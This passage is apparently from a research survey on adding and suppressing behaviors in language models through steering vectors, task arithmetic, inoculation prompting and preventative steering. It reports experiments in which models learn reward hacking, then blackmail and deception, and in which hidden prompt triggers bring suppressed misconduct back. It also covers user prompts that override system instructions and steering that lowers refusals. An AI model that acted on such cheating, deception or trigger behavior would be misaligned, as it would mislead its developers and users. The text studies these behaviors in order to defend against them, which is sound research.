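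Adding a trait requires choosing how much to add, which the geometry doesn't determine. Projection avoids this choice by always setting the first coordinate to zero, but zero isn't always neutral. If ordinary polite answers have a first coordinate of 0.5, projection removes their politeness too. It would also move an already harsh answer, at −1, up toward flattery.

### What distorts a comparison

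If none of a model's answers are malicious, subtracting a malice vector will seem to do nothing, however well the vector works, because the trait can't decrease any further. Similarly, adding a vector for a trait that the model already shows strongly will seem to do little, because the trait's score is already near the top of the scale.

Measuring changes in log-odds reduces this distortion. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model favors the young over the old 60 percent of the time. One influence raises this to 80 percent and the opposite one lowers it to 55 percent. The shifts are $\ln(0.80/0.20) - \ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98$ toward the young and 0.20 toward the old. On the same scale, a drop from 5 to 1 percent is a shift of 1.65, although it is only 4 percentage points. Most steering studies instead use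 scores from a language model judge, which aren't probabilities and can't be converted to log-odds.

Loss of coherence can make suppression look more effective than it is. Subtracting a flattery direction very strongly can make a model write gibberish, which can earn a perfect score for removing flattery because it contains none. Very strong addition gets no such benefit, because gibberish doesn't express the added trait. Researchers also often pick the best strength for each test, so a comparison can depend on how many strengths they tried for addition and for subtraction.

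### Inducing and suppressing concepts on AxBench

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tested both inducing and suppressing concepts with AxBench, a benchmark built around hundreds of concepts such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos." In the test of inducing, the steered model has to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated question. A judge scores how well the answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any of them is low.

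The researchers trained their vectors instead of averaging activations, and treated inducing and suppressing as different problems. An answer about finance full of biochemistry vocabulary is very improbable, while an answer without it is what the model would normally write. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), therefore adds the vector when it trains the model to prefer the answer with the concept, and projects the vector out when it trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer. The loss for each pair of answers is

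$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta^{+} \ell_{\text{add}}(c) - \ell_{\text{add}}(o)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta^{-} \ell_{\text{proj}}(o) - \ell_{\text{proj}}(c)\big)$$

where $c$ is the answer with the concept, $o$ the ordinary answer, $\ell$ the average log-probability per token under each operation, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from zero to one. The weight $\beta^{+}$ grows with the improbability of the concept answer in the original model, and $\beta^{-}$ is nearly always 1. The projection removes only positive amounts of the concept, so it leaves activations on the negative side alone.

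An earlier method used the same vector to induce and suppress a concept, flipping its sign between the two, and it scored only 0.17 to 0.22 at inducing concepts. These scores don't prove that inducing and suppressing need different operations, because the method also kept the model close to its original probabilities, which Wu and colleagues think was the main reason it failed. They also suppressed concepts in the tests by subtracting their own vector, even though they had trained it with projection. The table shows overall scores for RePS vectors and for a written instruction in the prompt.

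| Model and layer | Inducing, vector | Inducing, prompt | Suppressing, vector | Suppressing, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.756 | 0.698 | 1.205 | 1.397 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.606 | 0.731 | 0.929 | 1.396 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.892 | 1.075 | 1.100 | 1.447 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.624 | 1.072 | 0.834 | 1.431 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.230 | 1.486 | 1.035 | 1.297 |
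| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.269 | 1.547 | 1.031 | 1.258 |

Suppressing looks easier than inducing in the Gemma-2 models and harder in the Gemma-3 models, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, even though both run from 0 to 2. The suppression score replaces the concept score $s$ with $2 - s$, and its test prompts encourage the model to mention the concept, so a model that avoids the concept may lose points for ignoring the instruction. The comparison between model families is also uncertain, because the researchers let the Gemma-3 models write up to 768 tokens and the Gemma-2 models only 128, and longer answers tend to get higher induction scores.

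Prompting can serve as a rough baseline for comparing inducing a behavior with suppressing it. The vectors reached 58 to 108 percent of the prompt's score when inducing and 58 to 86 percent when suppressing. Relative to prompting, they were better at inducing than suppressing in the smallest model, but in the largest they reached 82 percent for both. This is weak evidence against a large general asymmetry, and it assumes that prompting induces and suppresses behavior equally well.

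A vector can suppress a concept without being trained to suppress it. Wu and colleagues also trained vectors only to imitate answers that contain the concept, then subtracted them. These vectors suppressed the concept slightly better than RePS vectors in Gemma-2 (1.211 against 1.205 in the first row of the table), but worse in Gemma-3 (for example, 0.912 against 1.035 at 12 billion parameters).

Subtraction did better than prompting when users tried to override the instruction. For 20 simple rules, such as responding with emojis or only in Spanish, the researchers wrote prompts that told the model to ignore its system prompt. In Gemma-3-12B, suppression scored 0.870 with the vector and 0.427 with a system prompt placed before the user's message. In the 27B model, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275. Larger models are better at following instructions, including instructions to ignore earlier ones,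 but a user's message can't switch off a vector. The vectors worked best on obvious features, such as emojis or a particular language, and poorly on the passive voice and the past tense.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, have since improved the scores for inducing. They train the vector and its strength together, and apply the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt. Their method scored 0.803 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.905 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen2.5-32B it slightly beat prompting, 1.102 to 1.060.

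They also tested whether steering impairs mathematical ability, which AxBench doesn't measure. Steering Gemma-2-9B toward an unrelated concept reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0 to 4.2 percent when the vector applied to every token, and to 66.8 percent when it applied only to the few prompt tokens. A written instruction to include the concept reduced accuracy only to 88.6 percent. They didn't test suppression, so it's unclear whether subtracting a concept would reduce accuracy as much.

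### Both directions on one scale

Izawa and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They added and subtracted the same vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini then scored every answer from 0 to 100 for both the trait and coherence. Half of the test prompts asked for the trait, so subtraction had a trait to remove.

Adding and subtracting a trait's direction both eventually reduced coherence, but adding it did so at lower strengths and more steeply. This held for all six traits in both models. In these experiments, then, a developer could suppress a trait more strongly than induce it before the text became incoherent.

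The researchers attribute the difference to how unusual the resulting text is. Adding evil or chronic helplessness pushes the model toward text it seldom writes, while subtracting them pushes it toward ordinary assistant behavior. But the trait was unusual for the model in all six cases, so the experiments can't separate the effect of adding a trait from the effect of moving away from normal behavior. Subtracting a trait the model shows by default, such as empathy, would separate them. If unusualness is the cause, coherence should collapse sooner when subtracting that trait than when adding it.

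Part of the damage comes from where the intervention happens. In each model, Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that largely control style. For humor in Qwen, the highest trait scores reachable with coherence at 80 or above averaged 17.8 when they added the vector to the layer's overall output and 60.7 when they steered only those heads. Subtracting through the same heads also suppressed traits further, with less loss of coherence. A comparison that uses the usual method of steering the layer's overall output may therefore underestimate how well both adding and subtracting work, possibly by different amounts.

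Standard capability tests missed most of this damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 percent for five of the six traits, even at steering strengths where the model's written answers had broken down. A steering study that checks for side effects only with multiple-choice questions can therefore fail to find them.

### Which traits respond to steering

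Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, added vectors for 50 behaviors to Llama 3.1 8B. As they increased the strength, expression of a trait typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. A study that tests only one strength could therefore find a large effect, a small one or none.

The results also varied by type of behavior. The table compares steering to prompting the same model to take on the trait, with scores from 0 to 100.

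| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can bring out a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This resembles the difference between conduct and capability. But the model probably does know about Marie Curie, since the prompt worked, and the vector didn't make it use that knowledge.

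The high scores also came with less relevant and less coherent answers. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, against about 80 and 88 for prompting. Many steered answers expressed the trait and ignored the question. The size of the gap between the two sets of examples used to make each vector didn't predict how well steering worked (the correlation was −0.045), so a developer can't use that gap to choose good vectors. Bas and Novak found that hallucination is easy to add, but they never subtracted their vectors, so we can't infer from their results whether it is easy to remove.

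Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, studied 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering adds at most 10 points. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if it starts low and steering barely changes it, or if the model won't produce the examples needed to build a vector.

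In Qwen, 28 traits were classified as steerable, 24 as natural and 1 as intractable. In gpt-oss, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable, excluding the trait "evil". All nine traits related to agentic work, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. The largest gains came from traits such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of 17 ways of talking to a patient were desirable, and the models' default behavior matched 16 of the 17 judgments.

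Adding appears to work better for bad traits than for good ones, partly because of the scale. A good trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, however strongly the vector acts on it. Subtracting the same vectors would show whether the models' good defaults are hard to move or just close to the maximum, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test negative strengths. The word "suppress" in their title refers to what post-training has suppressed.

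Their experiment with the evil trait tests whether a model can still produce a suppressed behavior. Gpt-oss refused to write the malicious examples, so the researchers built the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to put completing the task above honesty and consent. Adding that vector to the original model raised its average evil score to as high as 61.6. In some runs the model still refused, after noting in its written reasoning that the answer was becoming harmful. This supports the idea that safety training leaves much of an unwanted behavior in place, though the vector may also have added something the fine-tuning created.

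Wanted traits don't always combine well, either. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen with vectors for every pair of 19 general traits. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits ended up much weaker than when steered alone. In all 40, both traits were steerable rather than natural. A developer who adds several unusual traits at once may therefore weaken all of them.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

Comparing adding with subtracting depends on the vector having the right sign. In October 2026, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues reported in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that it often doesn't. They used averaging to build vectors for four purposes: positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies to provocation, and refusal of harmful requests. The vectors for three of these purposes pointed the wrong way in at least one model, including the vectors for honest disagreement, which did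 so in all three models.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One test counts the inputs where, after steering, a token that signals the wanted behavior is less probable than one that signals the opposite. As defined, the count includes inputs where the model already preferred the opposite token before steering. Random vectors scored 60 to 86 percent in most conditions, so a high score doesn't prove that a vector reversed the model's preference.

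The models' full answers give clearer evidence. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78 percent of harmful requests. Adding the vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered the refusal rate to between 36 and 44 percent, depending on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 62 percent to between 24 and 52 percent.

Azizi and colleagues explain this by how sensitive a model is to changes in the vector. They compute the second derivatives of a loss that measures the target behavior, which identify "sharp" directions where a tiny change has a large effect that varies from input to input. The average difference between two sets of examples includes some of these directions, perhaps because the sets also differ in wording or format. The repair projects the 15 sharpest directions $e_i$ out of the vector itself before adding it:

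$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15} (e_i \cdot v)\, e_i$$

Cleaning the vector removes only 1 to 5 percent of its squared length, but adding the cleaned vector raised refusals to 88–98 percent in Qwen and 74–76 percent in Llama. The cleaned vector also beat the original in all 25 conditions where the models wrote full answers.

Reversing the sign of a bad vector didn't work as well as cleaning it. At layer 10 of Qwen, the refusal rate was 68 percent with the reversed vector and 98 percent with the cleaned one. Without steering it was 78 percent, so refusals fell whether the researchers added the bad vector or subtracted it. With 50 answers per condition, the drop from 78 to 68 percent is only five answers. Still, adding and subtracting the same vector needn't have opposite effects on behavior, even though they are opposites in the formula.

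Azizi and colleagues also subtracted vectors to weaken refusals, but they scored those answers by a different method, so their results don't allow a direct comparison of inducing and suppressing. The findings still matter for studies that compare the two, because a failure to suppress a trait could come from a faulty vector rather than a weakness of subtraction.

### Adding and subtracting in the parameters

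Researchers can do similar arithmetic on a model's parameters. In task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer fine-tunes a copy of a model and records the change in every parameter:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} \pm \lambda \tau$$

Adding this task vector $\tau$, scaled by a strength $\lambda$, gives the model the new behavior. Subtracting it is meant to remove the behavior. For example, to make a model less toxic, a developer first trains a copy to be toxic and then subtracts what the training changed. *Plato's Form* (2026) summarizes the original finding as suppression "with limited side effects."

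Projection can also be applied to a model's parameters. *WAQS* (2026) describes methods that find a single direction for a behavior such as refusal and remove it from every parameter matrix that writes to the model's main stream of activations. Like task vectors, these edits apply to every input and stay in the model until someone reverses them.

Results from changing activations may not hold for changing parameters, and vice versa. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning a layer changes what that layer computes, while post-layer steering shifts the sum of the layer's input and what it computes. Each method can produce changes that the other can't, and training both together worked better than either alone.

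*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), a study of robot-control models, compares adding and subtracting a task's vector at equal size, measured by task success rate. Subtracting the vector from a model that could already do the task lowered its success rate to zero, while an unrelated control task stayed at 100 percent. Adding the same vector left the success rate at 50 percent on the task and 90 percent on the control. A random change of the same size reduced success on the task by only about 25 percent, so general damage to the model does not fully explain the effect of subtraction.

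Subtraction did clearly better in this comparison, but the model already had the skill, so adding more of it could only overshoot. When the starting point was the base model instead, adding a single task vector gave a success rate of 95 percent. In this case, each operation worked when the starting model had something for it to change.

The strength of the edit matters here too. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) used task vectors from other models to edit image classifiers by subtraction. At a strength of 0.5, accuracy on the unwanted task fell by 23.0 percentage points, and accuracy on two control tasks fell by 1.0 and 1.7. At a strength of 1, the losses were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. At higher strengths, accuracy on all three tasks fell together because the edit was damaging the model as a whole. A theoretical analysis, *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025),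 likewise finds that both adding and subtracting work only within a limited range of strengths. It also proves, for a simplified model, that addition fails at every strength when the two tasks contradict each other.

Later methods try to subtract less. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) compares a toxic model's task vector with those of other fine-tuned models and subtracts only the part unique to toxicity. Accuracy on control tasks fell more slowly when the researchers used more vectors to identify that part, presumably because the shared part included general language ability.

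Adding a direction can also affect more behavior than intended. Weight steering fine-tunes one copy of a model to refuse and another to comply, then adds the difference between their weights to the original model. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares this with an edit limited to the parameters most involved in refusal. When the strengths were set so that both methods refused harmful requests equally often, weight steering almost always refused more harmless requests.

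## Experiments that add the unwanted behavior in order to suppress it

In task arithmetic, developers train a copy of a model to be toxic, then subtract the resulting parameter changes from the original. In other methods, they induce the unwanted behavior in the model they intend to keep, for one of two reasons. Exposure to the behavior may give the model a clearer internal representation of it, which later training or steering can target. Alternatively, a temporary aid, such as an instruction or a steering vector, may elicit the behavior during training, so that the parameters need to change less to fit the training data. The developers then remove the aid.

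### Toxic text in pretraining

A model has to represent more features (topics, styles, grammatical roles) than its activations have dimensions, so features overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one. At zero, steering along a feature affects no other feature. At 0.8, each unit of steering also moves the activation 0.8 units along another feature's direction. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of $\sqrt{(N-M)/((N-1)M)}$ or more.

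The first experiment used a toy model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, where the minimum possible entanglement is 0.43. The features were short sequences of symbols from three artificial sources, one of which contributed less text than the others. Features from that source were more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as its share of the text grew. If toxicity works the same way, filtering out toxic text leaves the concept of toxicity entangled with unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity damages those too.

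They then trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent. To measure how well each model separated toxic from harmless text, they trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head. With 25 percent 4chan text, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none. But more heads had highly accurate classifiers, and those are the heads that matter for steering.

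The table shows the results of steering the 30 best heads away from toxicity. ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, with scores from 0 to 100. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means more damage to the model.

| 4chan text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
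| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10 percent. Above 10 percent, toxicity increased again but stayed lower than in the steered clean model.

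Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because medium and strong steering damaged the mixed model, whose training data included toxic text, more than the clean one. Comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen the benefit remains large, since weak steering of the mixed model reduced toxicity more than strong steering of the clean one and did much less damage. On Real Toxicity Prompts the benefit nearly disappears at higher strengths, where the mixed model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean one scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

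The toxic text also made DPO more effective. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10 percent 4chan text. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. Exposure helped steering and DPO, which both suppress behavior, much more than it helped plain imitation. This fits the idea that a model must represent a behavior to avoid it. Squeezing may also have been milder because toxic outputs were less improbable to begin with. Similarly, one of Tice and colleagues' models trained on misaligned documents early in pretraining ended up better aligned after post-training.

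The experiment used small models, and the mixed ones trained on more total text. The approach also makes the model worse wherever the correction is missing. When Li and colleagues attacked the strongly steered models with automatically optimized prompts, the attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the mixed one. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on both.

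### Asking for the bad behavior during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data often teaches a model a useful skill and a bad habit together. In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the answers unchanged but puts an instruction to show the bad habit before each example, trains on the result, and drops the instruction when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in October 2025, in separate papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

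Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Every example had both traits, so filtering the data could not have separated them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

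The softmax derivation suggests why, since imitation training pushes hardest on improbable answers. If a Spanish answer starts at a probability of 0.01, the push on its logit is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised that probability to 0.90, the push is only 0.10, so training changes the model much less.

Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula for how much a trait changes:

$$t_{\text{after}} - t_{\text{before}} = k\,(t_{\text{data}} - t_{\text{prompted}})$$

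Here $t_{\text{before}}$ and $t_{\text{after}}$ are the levels of the trait before and after training, measured without the instruction. The level in the training examples is $t_{\text{data}}$, and $t_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level the original model shows when given the instruction. The constant $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction, and it was close to 1 in their test on GPT-4.1 mini. Suppose a model starts at 5 on a 100-point scale, the training examples are at 90, and $k = 1$. Ordinary training raises the model to 90, while training with an instruction that already brings it to 80 raises it only to 15.

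The formula also explains a side effect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief, with an instruction asking for brevity, and the model learned almost only the playfulness. When the answers were instead empathetic and playful, and the instruction asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the instruction had already made the model's answers both more playful and more empathetic.

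If the formula is right, the instructions that most strongly elicit the habit before training should work best. That held moderately well in four of five tests, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions elicited the habit, but some still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted trait, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. So the formula can't be the whole explanation. Training may also teach the model to associate the habit with the instruction, so that the habit doesn't appear when the instruction is removed.

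The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. To prevent sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which the user's answer to a math problem was always right. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to answer in English, did little in any setting, so making the training prompts differ from those used later is not enough to suppress the behavior.

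### Reward hacking and wider misconduct

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before the training, presumably because it had picked up the format and syntax from the cheating examples. In preliminary experiments, longer training weakened the prompts' protection against reward hacking.

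Inoculation can also reduce emergent misalignment, which aligned documents in pretraining did not prevent. Tan and colleagues used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," with three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. The instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions with all three, though the models kept the narrow habit. The instruction has to describe the problem. With insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a nearly identical one without that mention had no effect.

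Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the method in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they also became more willing to blackmail, frame colleagues and deceive users. Training with a system prompt that described reward hacking as aligned behavior in this case prevented most of the wider misconduct. Models trained this way still cheated, but otherwise scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a 75 to 90 percent reduction in wider misconduct in their own reinforcement learning. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by researchers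 at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit.

They also tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. They then ran the same reinforcement learning without the special prompt. The model adopted the view and defended it in debate, but after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had received no protection. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprotected models.

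Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned in pretraining. Documents that created a new link, between reward hacking and a consequentialist style of ethics, did shape what the model learned later. It may also matter that a developer can remove a prompt after training, which leaves the cheating tied to a situation that no longer occurs, while a belief remains when the model is in use.

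### The behavior can come back

An inoculated model still has the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time when users asked in a particular format. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs. But giving the trained model the same instruction raised the rate to almost 100 percent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," also brought the persona back in many runs.

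In models inoculated during training on insecure code, even a system prompt describing a truth-seeking AI produced misaligned answers, though it had no such effect on the original model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that restore the most misconduct are those whose activations are closest to those of the inoculation prompt. Wording alone predicts this less well, so it is hard for a developer to guess the triggers. The invented token that O'Brien and colleagues used to mark unsafe text in inoculation midtraining had the same weakness. Negating the instruction or replacing the token with an English synonym often still triggered the misconduct.

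Some ways of training reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When they later restored the instruction, 21.6 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training data, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written it. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. These findings may partly explain why results are better in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers and usually reasons first. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a trigger and tries to remove its effect by training the model to respond as it would without the prompt.

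Like inoculation, adding good examples can leave misconduct that a developer may miss by testing only with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent good conversations. Under 0.4 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations lowered the rate with the same system prompt to 0.41 percent.

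### Adding a direction during fine-tuning

A steering vector can replace the instruction. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. According to Lambert, a developer supplies only a trait's name and a short description of it. A language model then writes contrasting system prompts, and the developer computes the vector from them in the usual way.

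Persona vectors have uses besides steering. The activation at the last token of a prompt, measured along the vector, predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its answer, so a developer can catch a problem before the model writes anything. Developers can also take this measurement on training examples to find those likely to shift the model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

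Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then removes it. Suppose the model normally sits at 2 along the direction for flattery, and matching the training data requires 10. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model by 8. If the developer adds 6 during training, the parameters have to supply only the remaining 2, and the model ends at 4 once the vector is removed. If the developer adds 10, the total starts at 12, so training lowers it by 2, and the model ends at zero once the vector is removed. The formula is the same as for inoculation, with a vector in place of the instruction, and Wichers and colleagues note that their explanation could apply to both.

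By the same arithmetic, preventative steering on harmless data should also lower a trait below its starting level, because training has to cancel the vector. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) reports that after preventative steering on normal medical data, Qwen2.5-7B's scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, with almost no change in general knowledge.

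Chen and Arditi also compared preventative steering with subtracting the vector at run time. They fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6 percent to 93 percent. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more willing to state things it doesn't know, and here it increased hallucination. They then adjusted each method until hallucination returned to its original level.

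| | Accuracy on new facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% | Preserved |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then subtraction at run time | 37% | Substantially worse |

The test is fair because both methods used the same facts and reached the same level of the trait, and preventative steering clearly did better. Subtraction probably did more harm because it acts on every answer, including true ones, after the model has already learned to produce facts and inventions in much the same way. However, the test covers only one model and one task.

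### The November 2026 audit

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested how the method affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, with preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the traits to between 89 and 100 percent. The table gives the trait level that remained at the highest strength, and the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in HarmBench, a standard test.

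| Model | Trait | Trait at strength 3 | Harmful answers, no steering | Harmful answers, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

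Preventative steering only partly suppressed the traits it targeted. The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination, and this did not show up in general knowledge or coherence scores. Much of the change may be a return to the models' earlier behavior, since the hallucination data had made them far more willing to answer harmful requests. The effects were smaller for sycophancy, and their direction varied between safety tests. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no change, while compliance with the unsafe requests in a second test rose from 42 to 59 percent.

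The suppression was weaker than in the experiment with new facts, perhaps because the audit steered a single layer while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The audit's data also contained direct examples of the trait, whereas hallucination was a by-product in the other experiment. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

They also subtracted the vectors at run time, which brought every trait below 6 percent. The audit can't show which method suppresses a trait better, even though these results look far better than the figures in the table, because the two methods started from different models. Subtraction acted on the original models, which showed the traits at only 4 to 34 percent, while preventative steering had to work against training that pushed the traits close to their maximum.

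### What happens to the division

Whether inoculation is additive or subtractive depends on the context in which the model is judged. Training with the instruction makes the bad behavior more likely when the instruction is present, but less likely in ordinary use than the same training without the instruction would. The method is therefore subtractive in ordinary use, even though the developer never removes or penalizes bad examples. Preventative steering is similar, since the developer adds a vector so that training moves the parameters less toward the trait, or even away from it.

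Including toxic text in pretraining data makes an undesired behavior more likely, so it fits neither the definition of adding desired behavior nor that of suppressing undesired behavior. It helps only if a later step suppresses the behavior. A developer who compared adding and suppressing at the pretraining stage alone would count it as a failure.

Omission is still the simpler choice when the bad examples are easy to find and teach nothing useful, because a model that never learned a habit has no trigger that could bring it back. Inoculation suits data like the capitalized Spanish answers, where deleting examples with the unwanted trait would also delete the wanted one. It requires only a description of the habit, not a label for each example, but a developer has to know in advance which habit to describe. Wichers and colleagues found that applying the instruction to data without the habit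 did not significantly harm the skills they were training, although one model became worse at following instructions.

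## Reports from the training of production models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, and their results may not hold for the much larger models that people use every day. Developers' own reports help fill this gap because they cover full-sized models after every stage of training, and some include measurements of behavior in real conversations as well as in tests.

The main weakness of these reports is a lack of controls. A developer usually changes several things between releases, as Anthropic did in its retraining after Claude 4, so a report can't show which change made a fault rarer. Developers also rarely release their training data, and they mostly choose the tests themselves and have their own models grade the answers. A report is stronger evidence when it includes a controlled comparison or lets outsiders judge the results, and OpenAI's account of how it replaced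 refusal training does both.

### How refusal training works

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to answer and which to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its reasoning model o3. OpenAI wrote a policy for each kind of risky request, such as requests for private data or for help with a crime. A model was given a request and the policy, reasoned about whether to comply or refuse, and answered. Another model discarded the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the production model to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended on whether the model refused correctly.

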